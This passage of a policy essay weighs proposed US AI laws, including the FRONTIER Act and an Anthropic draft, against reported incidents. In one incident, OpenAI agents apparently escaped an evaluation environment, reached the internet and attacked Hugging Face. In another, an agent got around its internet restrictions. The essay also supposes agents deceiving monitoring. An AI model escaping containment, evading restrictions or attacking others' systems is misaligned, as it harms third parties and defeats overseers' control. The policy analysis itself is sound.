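The exclusion for testing is a more serious obstacle. The bill defines red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as taking place in a "controlled environment". OpenAI's models escaped their controlled environment and reached the internet, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The government could therefore argue that the attack was no longer part of the test. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or limit to controlled environments, and OpenAI said the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation". A court could decide either way. If it ruled that the attack fell outside the test, the agents' pursuit of an unintended goal would probably be enough for an order, even without deaths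 or major damage.

The bill needs some exclusion of this kind, because companies would test less if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown. A sensible exclusion would cover anything that happens inside the test but stop applying once a system enters someone else's computers.

The FRONTIER Act would clearly have required OpenAI to report the incident, because it counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if it happens during a test and injures nobody. OpenAI identified its agents' role on 20 July and told the public on 21 July, before the Act's 72-hour deadline would have passed on 23 July. The Act would have made a larger difference afterwards, because the government could have ordered an independent assessment instead of relying on OpenAI to invite one. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it may not have required a report, since nobody was hurt. It would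 have applied if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

Suspending the model under the FRONTIER Act would have been much harder to justify. The agents had carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, but nothing published suggests damage close to $1 billion. The commerce secretary would have had to show that another attack could be that destructive and was imminent. Relevant evidence would include which systems the agents could reach, whether they could have tampered with the AI models that other companies download from Hugging Face, and whether OpenAI's new controls worked. Another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions in September, which strengthened the case that the controls did not work.

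Anthropic's draft would require the same scale of risk, and the department would have to convince a judge before acting. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by a leading AI company has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The lack of such an incident would make the government's case harder but would not decide it, because the draft is about the risk of such harm. The Senate draft cannot be applied to the attack until it has a published definition of an unsafe model.

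### Objections to the triggers

A threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage may be too high to stop a disaster in time. Officials would need to show only a risk of such harm, but the Hugging Face attack suggests that even a serious warning might not meet this test. It would be better to lower the threshold for milder measures. A loss of control could be enough to require an independent assessment or cut off a model's internet access for a week, while a long suspension would still need evidence of a possible catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act sets a lower threshold for assessments but not for restrictions, since even a narrow emergency order requires an imminent catastrophic risk. A lower threshold would produce more false alarms, but mistakenly cutting off internet access for a week would do much less harm than a mistaken ban.

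Officials could also abuse a broad power to punish a company they dislike. LawAI, a legal research organisation, criticised the order against Fable 5 as improvised and said it gave Anthropic no due process. It argued that Congress should legislate instead. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. However, a future administration could cite the threat from foreign intelligence services, as officials did in June, and claim that the bill's procedure did not apply.

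The FRONTIER Act would also prevent companies from challenging a provisional order in court, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order replaced it. A provisional order could last two and a half times as long as the one against Fable 5. Anthropic's proposal to require a judge's approval gives better protection, but it could cause delay if the evidence was secret or highly technical. Congress could let the secretary act alone for a few days and require a judge's approval after that.

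Another objection is that strict national rules would drive AI development abroad. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a similar warning about US state laws from Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group. He said some services might leave states where compliance is too difficult. A developer with huge data centres cannot move as easily as a website can block users in one state. Moving would not necessarily free it from the rules either, because the FRONTIER Act covers developers that do business in the United States, and the AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever companies train them. Few companies would relocate to avoid an audit or an incident report, but a long suspension would give them a stronger reason to. US law would also do little to restrain a Chinese developer with no American customers.

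Published evidence can be dangerous if it explains how to bypass a safeguard or make a weapon. Both House bills would exempt sensitive material from freedom of information laws, and the FRONTIER Act would let companies remove such details from public reports. But if the government keeps all the evidence secret, outsiders can't tell whether a restriction is justified, as happened with Fable 5. A public summary could give the type of test, the number of attempts, the success rate and the comparison with other tools, without the instructions. Independent experts with security clearance could check the rest. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The same practice would work for a flaw in a chatbot's safeguards, but not if the model's weights are already public, because the developer can't repair the copies people have downloaded.
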